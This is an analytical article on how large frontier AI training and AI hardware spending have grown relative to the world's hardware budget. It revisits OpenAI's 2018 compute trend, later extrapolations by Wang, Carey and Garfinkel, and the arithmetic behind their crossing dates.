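# Frontier AI's share of the world's computing hardware budget: the 2018 extrapolation, its outcome, and projections from 2026

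## What is compared with what: training runs, AI clouds and the world's hardware budget

Frontier AI models are the largest general-purpose AI systems of their day, and developers build them in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The price of a given amount of computation has fallen more slowly than that, so spending has risen too. If spending on the largest AI projects kept growing faster than spending on all computers, it would eventually take up the world's whole hardware budget. In 2018 OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, compared the growth of AI computing with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year and judged the limits to be far away. How far away they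 are depends on the growth rates and on what is counted in the numerator and denominator. A phrase like "AI's share of the world's computers" defines neither quantity.

### Units of computing work

AI developers use computers for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing an enormous body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output is good. One such computation, from start to finish, is a training run. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into ChatGPT. The same chips can do both, which matters for any forecast. OpenAI argued in 2018 that most neural-network computing still went to inference, so companies could switch existing chips to training if they had reason to. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's own computing went to research and training and about half to inference, according to *Introducing the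 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the chips, money and computation behind AI.

The smallest unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. In 2018 OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days to train.

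AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are processors specialized for the massively parallel arithmetic that training and inference require. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s and costs around $30,000, according to figures in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. At that full rate, one H100 would perform one petaflop/s-day of computation each day and could repeat AlexNet's whole training in under ten minutes.

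Chip speeds are comparable only at the same numerical precision, because halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

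Converting computing capacity, measured in H100e, into work done, measured in FLOP, requires a running time and a utilization rate, because no fleet runs at peak speed for long. Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for inference. By the measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

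### Four numerators and four denominators

The narrowest numerator for this share is a single training run. OpenAI chose it in 2018 because it thought the compute behind a single model was the best guide to how powerful the best models were. It warned that this number differs greatly from "total bulk compute", because limits on how many chips can usefully work in parallel kept single runs small.

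A developer's total compute is much larger than what goes into a final training run. It also includes experiments, failed attempts, the generation of artificial training data, and all the inference for customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on the final training runs of released models with their developers' total spending on research computing. Final runs made up 9.6% of that total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. If inference takes another half of all compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, a year's final runs are about a twentieth of what OpenAI uses. That figure is rough because it combines data from different years, but a forecast that treats one run's compute as a company's total will be off by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent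 nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies.

The next wider category is dedicated AI clouds, meaning all data centers equipped mainly with AI chips, whoever uses them. They serve frontier developers, smaller AI companies and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. The widest numerator, all AI hardware, adds AI machines in university, government and company server rooms, and chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. Because the market was growing fast, a delay of one quarter between sale and operation reduced the world total in operation at the end of 2025 by about a fifth.

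The denominator is usually the world's yearly hardware spending: data center systems such as servers, storage and network equipment, plus devices such as PCs and phones. Semiconductor revenue, the money chipmakers take in, includes chips for cars and washing machines but excludes everything in a server that isn't a chip. That omission is large. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that AI chips make up only 44% of the average hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run, with most of the rest going to other server parts and the network.

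Comparison with the stock of installed AI chips is narrower, showing only how much AI hardware frontier developers have relative to its other users. A developer could hold half of that stock even if AI accounted for a small share of the computer industry's sales. Finally, GDP shows how much an economy could spend on computing if it shifted resources from other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital expenditure in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, but that sum includes data center buildings as well as computers.

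A hypothetical world with round numbers shows how much the result depends on these choices. In one year, this world spends $1,000 billion on hardware, its chipmakers take in $400 billion, and its GDP is $100,000 billion. Buyers spend $200 billion on AI hardware, half of it on the chips themselves. Of the $200 billion, $160 billion is spent on dedicated AI clouds, including $40 billion on machines that the largest developer will use. That developer has 1.5 million of the 10 million H100e in operation, and its largest training run uses $16 billion worth of machines for three months.

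| Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run, hardware value used up ($1 billion) | Hardware budget | 0.1% |
| Largest run, purchase price of its machines ($16 billion) | Hardware budget | 1.6% |
| Largest developer, machines bought for its use ($40 billion) | Hardware budget | 4% |
| Largest developer, capacity in use (1.5 million H100e) | Installed AI chips | 15% |
| Dedicated AI clouds ($160 billion) | Hardware budget | 16% |
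| All AI hardware ($200 billion) | Hardware budget | 20% |
| AI chips alone ($100 billion) | Semiconductor revenue | 25% |
| All AI hardware ($200 billion) | Semiconductor revenue | 50% |
| All AI hardware ($200 billion) | GDP | 0.2% |

The 50% figure is wrong because it divides whole servers by bare chips. The other shares are correct and range from a thousandth to a quarter.

### Stock and flow

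The $1 billion and the $16 billion in the table describe the same training run. The $16 billion is the purchase price of the machines it uses, and the $1 billion is the amortized cost, the part of that price attributed to the run. If the machines last four years, a three-month run takes up 3 of their 48 months, so its amortized cost is one sixteenth of their purchase price. A hardware budget is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while the machines in data centers are a stock bought over several years. A run uses part of that stock for weeks or months, after which the machines are free for other work.

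Four years is a reasonable life for this purpose. Epoch AI found that, for chip designs since 2017's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Chips remain in use for less demanding work after that. Cloud companies used to assume about six years for their chips and servers, according to South China Morning Post's *AI's US$400 billion problem*, while the critics in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* expect two or three. The three-month run uses up one twenty-fourth of the price if the hardware lasts six years, and one eighth if it lasts two.

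Cottier and colleagues do it a little differently. They let hardware lose value at the rate at which newer chips improve, which leaves it worth about 72% of its price after a year. In simplified form:

amortized cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

Three months then cost about 8% of the hardware's starting value. The hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost an estimated $800 million to buy, while the estimated amortized cost, including energy, was $40 million.

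Purchase price and amortized cost are both valid measures, but they have different upper limits. Suppose the world spends a steady $1,000 billion a year on machines that last four years, so that it owns machines that cost $4,000 billion. A training run that used all of them for three months would occupy hardware worth 400% of the yearly budget but use up only $250 billion, or 25%. A three-month run could therefore never reach half the budget by amortized cost, but it could pass 100% by purchase price with most of the world's computers still free. The clean comparison is between what buyers spend on AI hardware in a year and what they spend on all hardware in the same year.

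### From compute growth to spending growth

Trends in AI usually come in FLOP and budgets in dollars. Price-performance, the computing capacity that a dollar buys, connects the two:

spending growth = compute growth ÷ price-performance growth

Each term is a yearly growth factor, so 1.5 means 50% growth a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs on the same page.

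A single year can differ a lot from this. Epoch AI's more detailed study of chip prices gives a range of 36% to 66% for the yearly improvement in compute per dollar, so fivefold growth in compute would take between 3.7 and 3.0 times the spending. The improvement was also uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The same growth in compute would have meant 4.7 times the spending at the slower rate and 2.5 times at the faster one.

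The dollar cost of a single training run can also be calculated from its FLOP. Denain and Wu divide the FLOP by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price. A run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with the H100's speed, running at 25% of peak and rented at $2 an hour, needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million.

Longer training runs get more compute out of the same machines. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. In the example above, amortized cost still grows 3.4-fold a year, but the purchase price of the machines behind the run grows only 3.4 ÷ 1.4, or 2.4-fold. This helps to explain why Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew just 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that once a run would take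 more than about nine months, a developer does better to wait and start later with improved chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, and more compute must then come from more chips or better ones.

The formula also treats prices as fixed however much AI companies buy, which is reasonable for a small customer. For investment on the scale of the whole economy, *GATE* assumes that each additional unit of compute costs more than the last, because the semiconductor supply chain takes time to expand. The larger AI's share, the more its spending will exceed the result of the simple division.

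### The time to reach half

Let s be AI's share today, and let r be the numerator's yearly growth factor divided by the denominator's. After t years the share is s × r^t. Setting that equal to one half gives the crossing time:

t = ln(0.5/s) / ln(r)

If r is 1 or less, a share below half never reaches half. Both growth factors have to be in the same unit, and it is easy to mix up spending and computing power. In 2025 the largest cloud companies raised their capital expenditure by about 70%, while the world's AI computing power roughly tripled.

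In an example from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their use quadruples every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a factor of r = 4/3 each year and passes half after 3.2 years.

An error in the starting share s changes the forecast much more when growth is slow. If s is wrong by a factor of ten, the crossing moves by 1.3 years at r = 6 and by eight years at r = 4/3. Confusing a training run with a developer therefore matters little at the faster rate but ruins the forecast at the slower one.

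If Epoch AI's illustration is extended, the two companies have 84% of the total after five years and an impossible 112% after six. A part can't outgrow the whole for long, because as its share rises, the whole's growth rate approaches its own. Holding the total to a tripling each year also implicitly assumes that growth slows for everyone else. Their compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the fifth, and in the sixth it would have to be negative.

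The remedy is to compare AI hardware with all other hardware, not with a total that contains it. Half the total is then the point at which the two are equal:

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(q)

Here q is the growth factor of AI hardware divided by that of all other hardware. The same method works for comparing two companies with everyone else. If other hardware keeps growing 2.75-fold a year, q is 1.45, and AI's share reaches half after 3.7 years instead of 3.2. The share is 62% after five years, and it approaches 100% without ever passing it. The choice of formula hardly matters for a tiny share that grows very fast. For a share that starts at a thousandth of the total and gains sixfold a year, the two formulas' times to reach half differ by less than five months. However, the second formula lets total growth speed up as AI's share rises, in this example from threefold a year to about 3.5-fold by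 the sixth year, which would require building more factories.

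## 2018: from OpenAI's compute trend to half of the world's hardware

The comparison between AI computing and the world's hardware budget goes back to *AI and compute*, a blog post OpenAI published on May 16, 2018. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much compute had gone into well-known AI training runs since 2012, and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months. It rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise.

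### How OpenAI counted the operations

Many papers don't report how many operations a training run took, so OpenAI reconstructed the number in one of two ways. Where a paper described the model closely enough, the researchers counted. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one picture, and each step is two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to correct the model's internal numbers. That takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so the count triples. AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million pictures through the model 90 times:

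0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

Where a paper gave only the hardware and the training time, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the days of training and an assumed utilization, usually a third. AlexNet's developers used two consumer graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, for five to six days:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

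In OpenAI's more exact figures, counting operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet and timing the chips gives 0.0058.

The two methods don't always agree that closely. For an experiment called Neural Architecture Search, in which a program trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, counting gives 22 petaflop/s-days and timing gives 31. The estimate for one of the larger runs in the data set, a translation system, is partly a guess. OpenAI had the training time of a published version and knew that the production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but went through it only once instead of ten times. The production version therefore took 10 to 100 times as much computation, and OpenAI used a factor of about 32. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

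Errors of that size hardly affect the trend. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, a press report on the post, put AlphaGo Zero at about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, 310,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings. The doubling time over the same period would be 3.1 months if AlphaGo Zero had actually used three times as much compute, and 3.7 months if it had used a third as much.

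The choice of models is a weaker point. OpenAI chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate, so the list tracks the largest training runs and leaves out most AI research. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind later language models. Training the Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero.

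### More chips, and only partly better ones

OpenAI attributed the trend partly to chips that did more work for the same price, but mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

Its short history of the period fits this. From 2012 to 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs, each performing 1 to 2 trillion operations per second. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each performing 5 to 10 trillion. Chip speed had risen about fivefold and the number of chips more than tenfold. Even larger runs were of limited use because the usual way of dividing the work, giving each chip a different part of the data, brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers got around this by letting the model process far more examples between corrections, training thousands of candidate designs side by side, or having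 a program generate its own training data by playing games against itself.

So most of the growth had to come from higher spending. OpenAI thought the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost "single digit millions of dollars" to buy, and that its amortized cost was much lower.

### What OpenAI claimed about the future

OpenAI argued that the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. Start-ups were developing chips made for AI, developers could combine several of the new methods for using chips in parallel, and companies could afford much larger fleets of chips. But it also said that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. OpenAI cautioned that past trends were not enough to predict how long this one would last, and it did not forecast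 a date or a share. It concluded that work on AI safety and malicious use had to start early.

OpenAI's post cites the $1 trillion annual hardware budget as evidence that "absolute limits remain far away". The limit was far away in dollars, since a year's worth of the world's hardware cost 200,000 times as much as a $5 million machine. But 200,000-fold growth takes only 17.6 doublings, or five years at 3.4 months each. On OpenAI's trend line, a single training run would use hardware worth the whole budget in May 2023. The limit was therefore not far from the "several more years" in OpenAI's post, which never compared the two.

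### Wang's extrapolation

Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog NextBigFuture, did put them together. His figures match the first version of OpenAI's post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted that version on May 17, 2018, and OpenAI later changed the figures to 3.4 months and two years. Wang therefore wrote no earlier than mid-May 2018, and most likely later that year. The change in doubling time makes little difference, because a tenth of a month adds up to seven weeks over 16 doublings.

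Wang estimated that another 300,000-fold rise in compute, like the one already observed, would increase the cost of AI projects from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars. He also projected that if dedicated AI clouds grew to about 30% of the world's hardware, AI projects would need all of that share around 2025 and more than 50% of the world's hardware three months later.

The 30% is the supply, the share of the world's hardware that Wang imagined in data centers built for AI, and he didn't derive it from OpenAI's data. The 50% is how much the projects would need if the trend continued. Their demand would catch up with the supply around 2025, and after that they could grow at the old rate only by taking hardware from other computer users. So Wang's result is better read as an estimate of when the trend would start to conflict with the rest of the computer industry's need for hardware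 than as a prediction that AI would hold half of the world's hardware by the middle of the decade.

The exact size of the assumed supply doesn't matter much. If AI clouds made up only 10% of the world's hardware, projects would fill them a little over five months (1.6 doublings) sooner.

Wang cautioned that more efficient chips could delay the date by a few years, and that the growth would continue only if AI produced enough value to pay for it. OpenAI made the second point too, in its remark about economic incentives. That condition is demanding, because machines worth $300 billion with a working life of four years cost $75 billion a year, whereas AlphaGo Zero, at the top end of OpenAI's trend, was a research demonstration in a board game. The $75 billion doesn't include electricity, buildings or staff.

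### The arithmetic again

If spending grew exactly as fast as compute, another 300,000-fold rise would take a starting cost of $1 million to $300 billion, and one of $9 million to $2.7 trillion. "Hundreds of billions" would therefore fit only a starting cost of about $3 million or less.

A separate calculation using chips released after Wang wrote supports the order of magnitude of his amount. A run 300,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero would take about 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP. With H100 chips at 25% of peak speed, as in Denain and Wu's cost example, that is 52 billion chip-hours, or 24 million chips running for three months. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $720 billion.

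His date is harder to reproduce. Thirty percent of a $1 trillion budget is $300 billion, and from $5 million that is a 60,000-fold increase:

log2(300 billion / 5 million) = 15.9 doublings

15.9 doublings × 3.4 months = 54 months, or 4.5 years

Counted from May 2018, this gives November 2022, more than two years before Wang's date. The calculation assumes that chips never get cheaper, so spending grows as fast as compute. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) allowed for falling prices and estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the date for reaching the $300 billion moves to between the second half of 2023 and January 2025.

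A date around 2025 thus fits the slow end of that range, where spending doubles about every five months. But the last step of the extrapolation, "over 50% three months later", fits OpenAI's original pace instead. To go from 30% to 50%, a project's hardware has to grow by a factor of 1.67, or 0.74 doublings, which takes 2.5 months at the original pace and 3.7 months at the slower one. At the original pace, however, the project would have reached 30% in 2022.

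The same numbers can be used to check Wang's remark about efficient chips. Steady price declines of the size Carey considered delay the date by nine months to a little over two years. A single breakthrough that let chips do ten times as much work per dollar would set the trend back by 3.3 doublings, or 11 months. A three-year delay would require a chip about 1,500 times better. A delay of "a few years" is plausible only if chips improve quickly throughout the period or if the growth of compute itself slows down.

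### What a trillion dollars of hardware consisted of

OpenAI didn't explain what it counted in the world's hardware budget, but its figure can be checked against estimates of worldwide IT spending from the market research firm Gartner. In April 2018, Gartner (2018) expected buyers to spend $188 billion that year on data center systems and $706 billion on devices, a total of $894 billion. A year later, Gartner (2019) put the 2018 figures at $210 billion and $667 billion, a total of $877 billion.

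If OpenAI meant these two categories, a trillion was therefore about 14% too high. At a doubling every 3.4 months, the difference moves a crossing date by less than three weeks.

The composition of the sum is a bigger problem for the extrapolation. Devices such as phones and tablets, which are not used to train frontier models, made up 76% of it. Half of the hardware budget was $438 billion, more than twice the $210 billion spent on all the world's servers, storage and data center networks. Even 30% was $263 billion, so dedicated AI clouds on the scale Wang supposed would have cost more each year than all data centers spent on equipment in 2018. For AI to reach half, data center spending had to multiply first, and either factories that made parts for phones and laptops had to switch to AI servers or companies had to build new factories.

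### Which assumption moves the date

The table below shows how many years after May 2018 the hardware for the largest project would cost half of the yearly budget, with the calendar year in parentheses. The doubling times are for spending. The budgets are OpenAI's $1 trillion, Gartner's total for 2018, Gartner's figure for data center systems alone, and a budget that has doubled to $2 trillion.

| Hardware cost in 2018 | Yearly budget | Doubling every 3.4 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
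|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 trillion | 4.7 (2023) | 8.3 (2026) | 16.6 (2034) |
| $1 million | $1 trillion | 5.4 (2023) | 9.5 (2027) | 18.9 (2037) |
| $9 million | $1 trillion | 4.5 (2022) | 7.9 (2026) | 15.8 (2034) |
| $5 million | $877 billion | 4.7 (2023) | 8.2 (2026) | 16.4 (2034) |
| $5 million | $210 billion | 4.1 (2022) | 7.2 (2025) | 14.4 (2032) |
| $5 million | $2 trillion | 5.0 (2023) | 8.8 (2027) | 17.6 (2035) |

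The date depends far more on the doubling time than on the other assumptions. Going from 3.4 to 12 months adds about 12 years in the top row. "Single digit millions" leaves a ninefold uncertainty about the starting cost, but at the original pace that changes the date by less than a year. Counting all hardware instead of data center systems alone makes the budget nearly five times larger, which changes the date by about eight months. With yearly doublings, the starting cost changes the date by about three years and the definition of the budget by a little over two.

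A 2018 forecast was therefore sensitive to the growth rate and to almost no other number, and the growth rate had the least support. Training costs have since grown about 3.5-fold a year, by the Epoch AI estimate quoted earlier. That is a doubling every six and a half months, which is close to the middle column.

### Six years of data

Compute doubled 18 times in the roughly six years the trend covered, and Wang's extrapolation needed almost 16 more doublings to reach 30% of the hardware budget. There were good reasons to expect these to be harder than the first 18. In 2012 a record-setting run needed two consumer graphics cards. Once a research group knows how to make the cards work together, it can go from two to a few hundred or a few thousand within an ordinary company budget, but it can only make that jump once. Growing from $5 million to $300 billion requires finding new money at every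 doubling, and the last doubling alone costs $150 billion.

In a later addendum, OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and found that the compute used in AI training runs had doubled only about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. If compute grows no faster than chips improve, spending on the largest runs stays level and AI's share of the hardware budget doesn't rise. The 2023 crossing date therefore depends on extending the trend from 2012 to 2018, since the earlier trend never produces a crossing. OpenAI thought the faster growth after 2012 reflected both earlier limits on how much compute researchers could use and their willingness to spend on larger experiments. That willingness can run out, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the faster pace to last until a particular year.

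### A purchase price against a yearly flow

The extrapolation also divides the price of a stock of machines by a year's sales, which understates the share of new hardware that AI would have to buy. In the last step, projects grow from 30% to 50% of the budget in 2.5 months, and the machines they use rise in value from $300 billion to $500 billion. At $1 trillion a year, manufacturers sell about $209 billion of hardware in that time. If the projects had to buy their additional machines new, they would need 96% of those sales, even though their whole stock would be worth only half a year's sales.

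If the stock of machines doubles every 3.4 months, yearly purchases would reach $500 billion, half of the budget, about four months before the stock does. Growth at that pace requires yearly purchases of 2.4 times the stock's current value, so projects would be buying at that rate once they owned machines worth $204 billion. With yearly doublings, projects buy only 0.7 times the value of their stock each year, and purchases reach half of the budget about six months after the stock does. These figures leave out the replacement of old machines, but they suggest that confusing the stock with yearly purchases shifts the forecast by months at most.

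It is a much bigger problem for the idea that AI would "use" half of the world's hardware. A three-month run on $500 billion worth of machines has an amortized cost of only about $31 billion, or 3% of a year's budget.

The numerator has a related mismatch, because OpenAI's single-digit millions were the price of the hardware behind one training run, while Wang's conclusion concerns AI projects in general. A single run leaves out inference, which was then the larger part of neural-network computing. If all AI hardware was worth ten times as much as the hardware used in the largest run, and grew at the same rate, AI as a whole would reach half of the budget 3.3 doublings before the largest run did, or 11 months at the original pace. But there was no reason for the two to grow at the same rate. The largest run could grow faster than the industry for as long as developers could gather existing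 chips into a single run. After that, it could grow only as fast as they bought new ones.

### A budget that stays the same

A fixed budget of $1 trillion agreed with market forecasts of the time, as total spending was hardly growing without AI. In April 2019, Gartner expected spending on data center systems and devices to fall to $859 billion that year and recover to $884 billion in 2020.

With AI on the scale that Wang described, the world's hardware budget could have stayed fixed only if other buyers gave up one server or phone for each one that went to AI. Suppose instead that they kept spending $1 trillion a year. AI projects would then reach half of the total only when they also spent $1 trillion a year, as in the last row of the table. That is one doubling later than with a fixed budget, a delay of just 3.4 months at the original pace. At that pace, AI purchases would grow from $100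 billion to $1 trillion a year in 11 months, and manufacturers would have to raise the world's total hardware output from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion a year in the same period.

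## 2018 to 2022: estimates of when money or chips would run out

Wang measured the trend against the world's hardware, but most others who extended it between 2018 and 2022 used a tighter limit, the amount one company or government could pay for a single model. A $20 billion project would take up 2% of OpenAI's $1 trillion figure for the world's hardware budget, and a $200 billion project would take up 20%. If nobody will pay more than $200 billion, the growth of the largest projects has to slow before any of them gets close to using half of the world's hardware.

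### Carey's two ceilings

In July 2018, Carey calculated how long the trend could last, using the cost of the largest experiment so far, how fast that cost was rising, and the most anyone might pay.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware behind it cost up to $35 million, but other projects used the same machines. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices. Carey guessed that Google's own cost was a tenth of that, and that earlier experiments brought the total to between $3 million and $10 million. His starting figure is the cost of the computing a whole project used, whereas OpenAI's "single digit millions" were the purchase price of the machines behind one run.

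Compute that doubles every 3.5 months rises tenfold in 0.97 years, or by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The price of computation had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but recently only tenfold every 12 years. That is 0.25 or 0.08 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting it leaves a yearly rise in cost of 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude, so the largest experiment gets ten times more expensive every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey's published range is 1.1 to 1.4 years, because his formula treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises per year when it is the number of years per tenfold rise. The time to reach a ceiling is:

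years = log10(ceiling ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold rise

| Ceiling for one experiment | Tenfold rises needed | Carey's estimate | With the formula corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 3.3 | 3.5 to 4.5 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| $200 billion | 4.3 | 5 to 6 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | 7.3 | 3 to 4 years more | 7.7 to 9.3 years in total |

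The $20 billion was about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google, so the first row applies to a company that spends that whole budget on one experiment. The $200 billion was 1% of US GDP. In the last row, specialized chips cut costs 1,000-fold on top of the usual price decline. Carey's overall range was 3.5 to 10 years, and he thought the trend could last much longer only if economic output began to grow tenfold a year or more.

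Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey thought this bold, because he estimated that companies would have dropped out by then and that the government would have to do the same within another year.

The trend ended sooner than either of them had allowed for. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, gives the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That was only twice the compute used for AlphaGo Zero more than two years earlier. The run probably cost about $4.6 million, less than a four-thousandth of Carey's ceiling for companies. Developers fell behind the trend long before they ran out of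 money. Carey had called his figures upper bounds, which give little indication of when a trend will actually stop.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents

Carey based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan Project. But the source he quotes divides three years of spending, $2 billion, by the GDP of 1945 alone, so the yearly average was about a third of a percent. Epoch AI estimates that the project's spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in today's economy.

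Estimates of the Apollo moon program's cost differ even more. Carey puts NASA's budget at about 0.5% of GDP in those years, Epoch AI says it peaked at about 0.8%, and Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2%. On the old trend, these differences have little effect on when government money would run out. Lowering Carey's ceiling from 1% to 0.4% of GDP makes that date five or six months earlier, and raising it from 0.4% to 2.2% makes the date nine to eleven months later.

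The analogy is more doubtful. Taxpayers funded the bomb and the moon landings without expecting revenue, whereas a company that expects to sell a model's output can justify spending more, and can borrow to do it. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI, nearly $1 trillion in 2026 by the Epoch AI estimate quoted earlier, is about eight times the Manhattan Project's peak spending in today's money. That sum covers many models, inference and buildings, so it doesn't disprove a ceiling on a single experiment, but it shows that the precedents are no guide to what a whole industry will spend.

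### Garfinkel's reply: more compute, lower returns

OpenAI had presented its trend as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a short reply revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown much faster than they thought, each increase in compute must have achieved less than they thought. And if most of the growth came from rising budgets, it was also less sustainable than they thought. Progress should then slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level.

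Suppose the best score on a test of AI ability rose by 6 points between 2012 and 2018, entirely because of compute. Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law, doubling just under three times, would credit each doubling with about 2 points. OpenAI's data shows 18 doublings, so each added only a third of a point. Once budgets stop growing and compute goes back to doubling every two years, that person would expect the score to rise by about a point a year, but OpenAI's data implies a sixth of a point a year.

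Garfinkel considered this the natural reading, because in other fields people take fast-rising research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending has grown exponentially while new drugs arrive at a steady rate. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the richest projects, and that such data matters less if progress depends on the compute a typical good researcher can get.

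Garfinkel's notes describe an argument that would defeat his own. Someone making it would first estimate the compute needed to match the human brain, without relying on AI's recent rate of progress. They would then have to show that developers will reach this amount before growth in compute hits its limits, and that having it would be almost enough to train systems that can do much of what people do. If so, faster growth would mean reaching the threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten, even if each doubling so far had achieved little. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all the steps convincing.

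Carey had supplied material for the first two. The median published estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain for the 18 years of a human childhood was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached within 3.5 years. But the estimates ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, depending on how much biological detail the simulation includes. Garfinkel had good reason for doubt, since the lowest estimate was less than the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero and the highest was far more than any budget could buy.

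*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, treated capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is higher than people believed, then either the algorithms are worse or capability is better than they thought. The reply conceded that the first was the more natural correction, but held that overall progress could still speed up as compute approached the level of the brain. A commenter asked what would follow if people knew exactly which level of ability counted as human-level AI, and got the answer that Garfinkel would then be right, provided that people had already known how far AI was from that level and how fast it was approaching. The disagreement is over whether a forecast should start from observed progress or from a required amount of compute. OpenAI's data makes the outlook for AI progress worse under the first approach and better under the second.

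*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,058 research papers and found evidence of low returns to computation. In image recognition, the computation needed rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took roughly 500 times as much. In theory, the fourth power, or 16 times as much, might be enough. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along these lines was quickly becoming unsustainable.

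Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, but his expectation of a disappointing plateau has held up badly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 largely to building giant data centers. The returns per doubling, though low, were evidently high enough for companies to keep paying for more doublings.

### The trend priced at cloud rates

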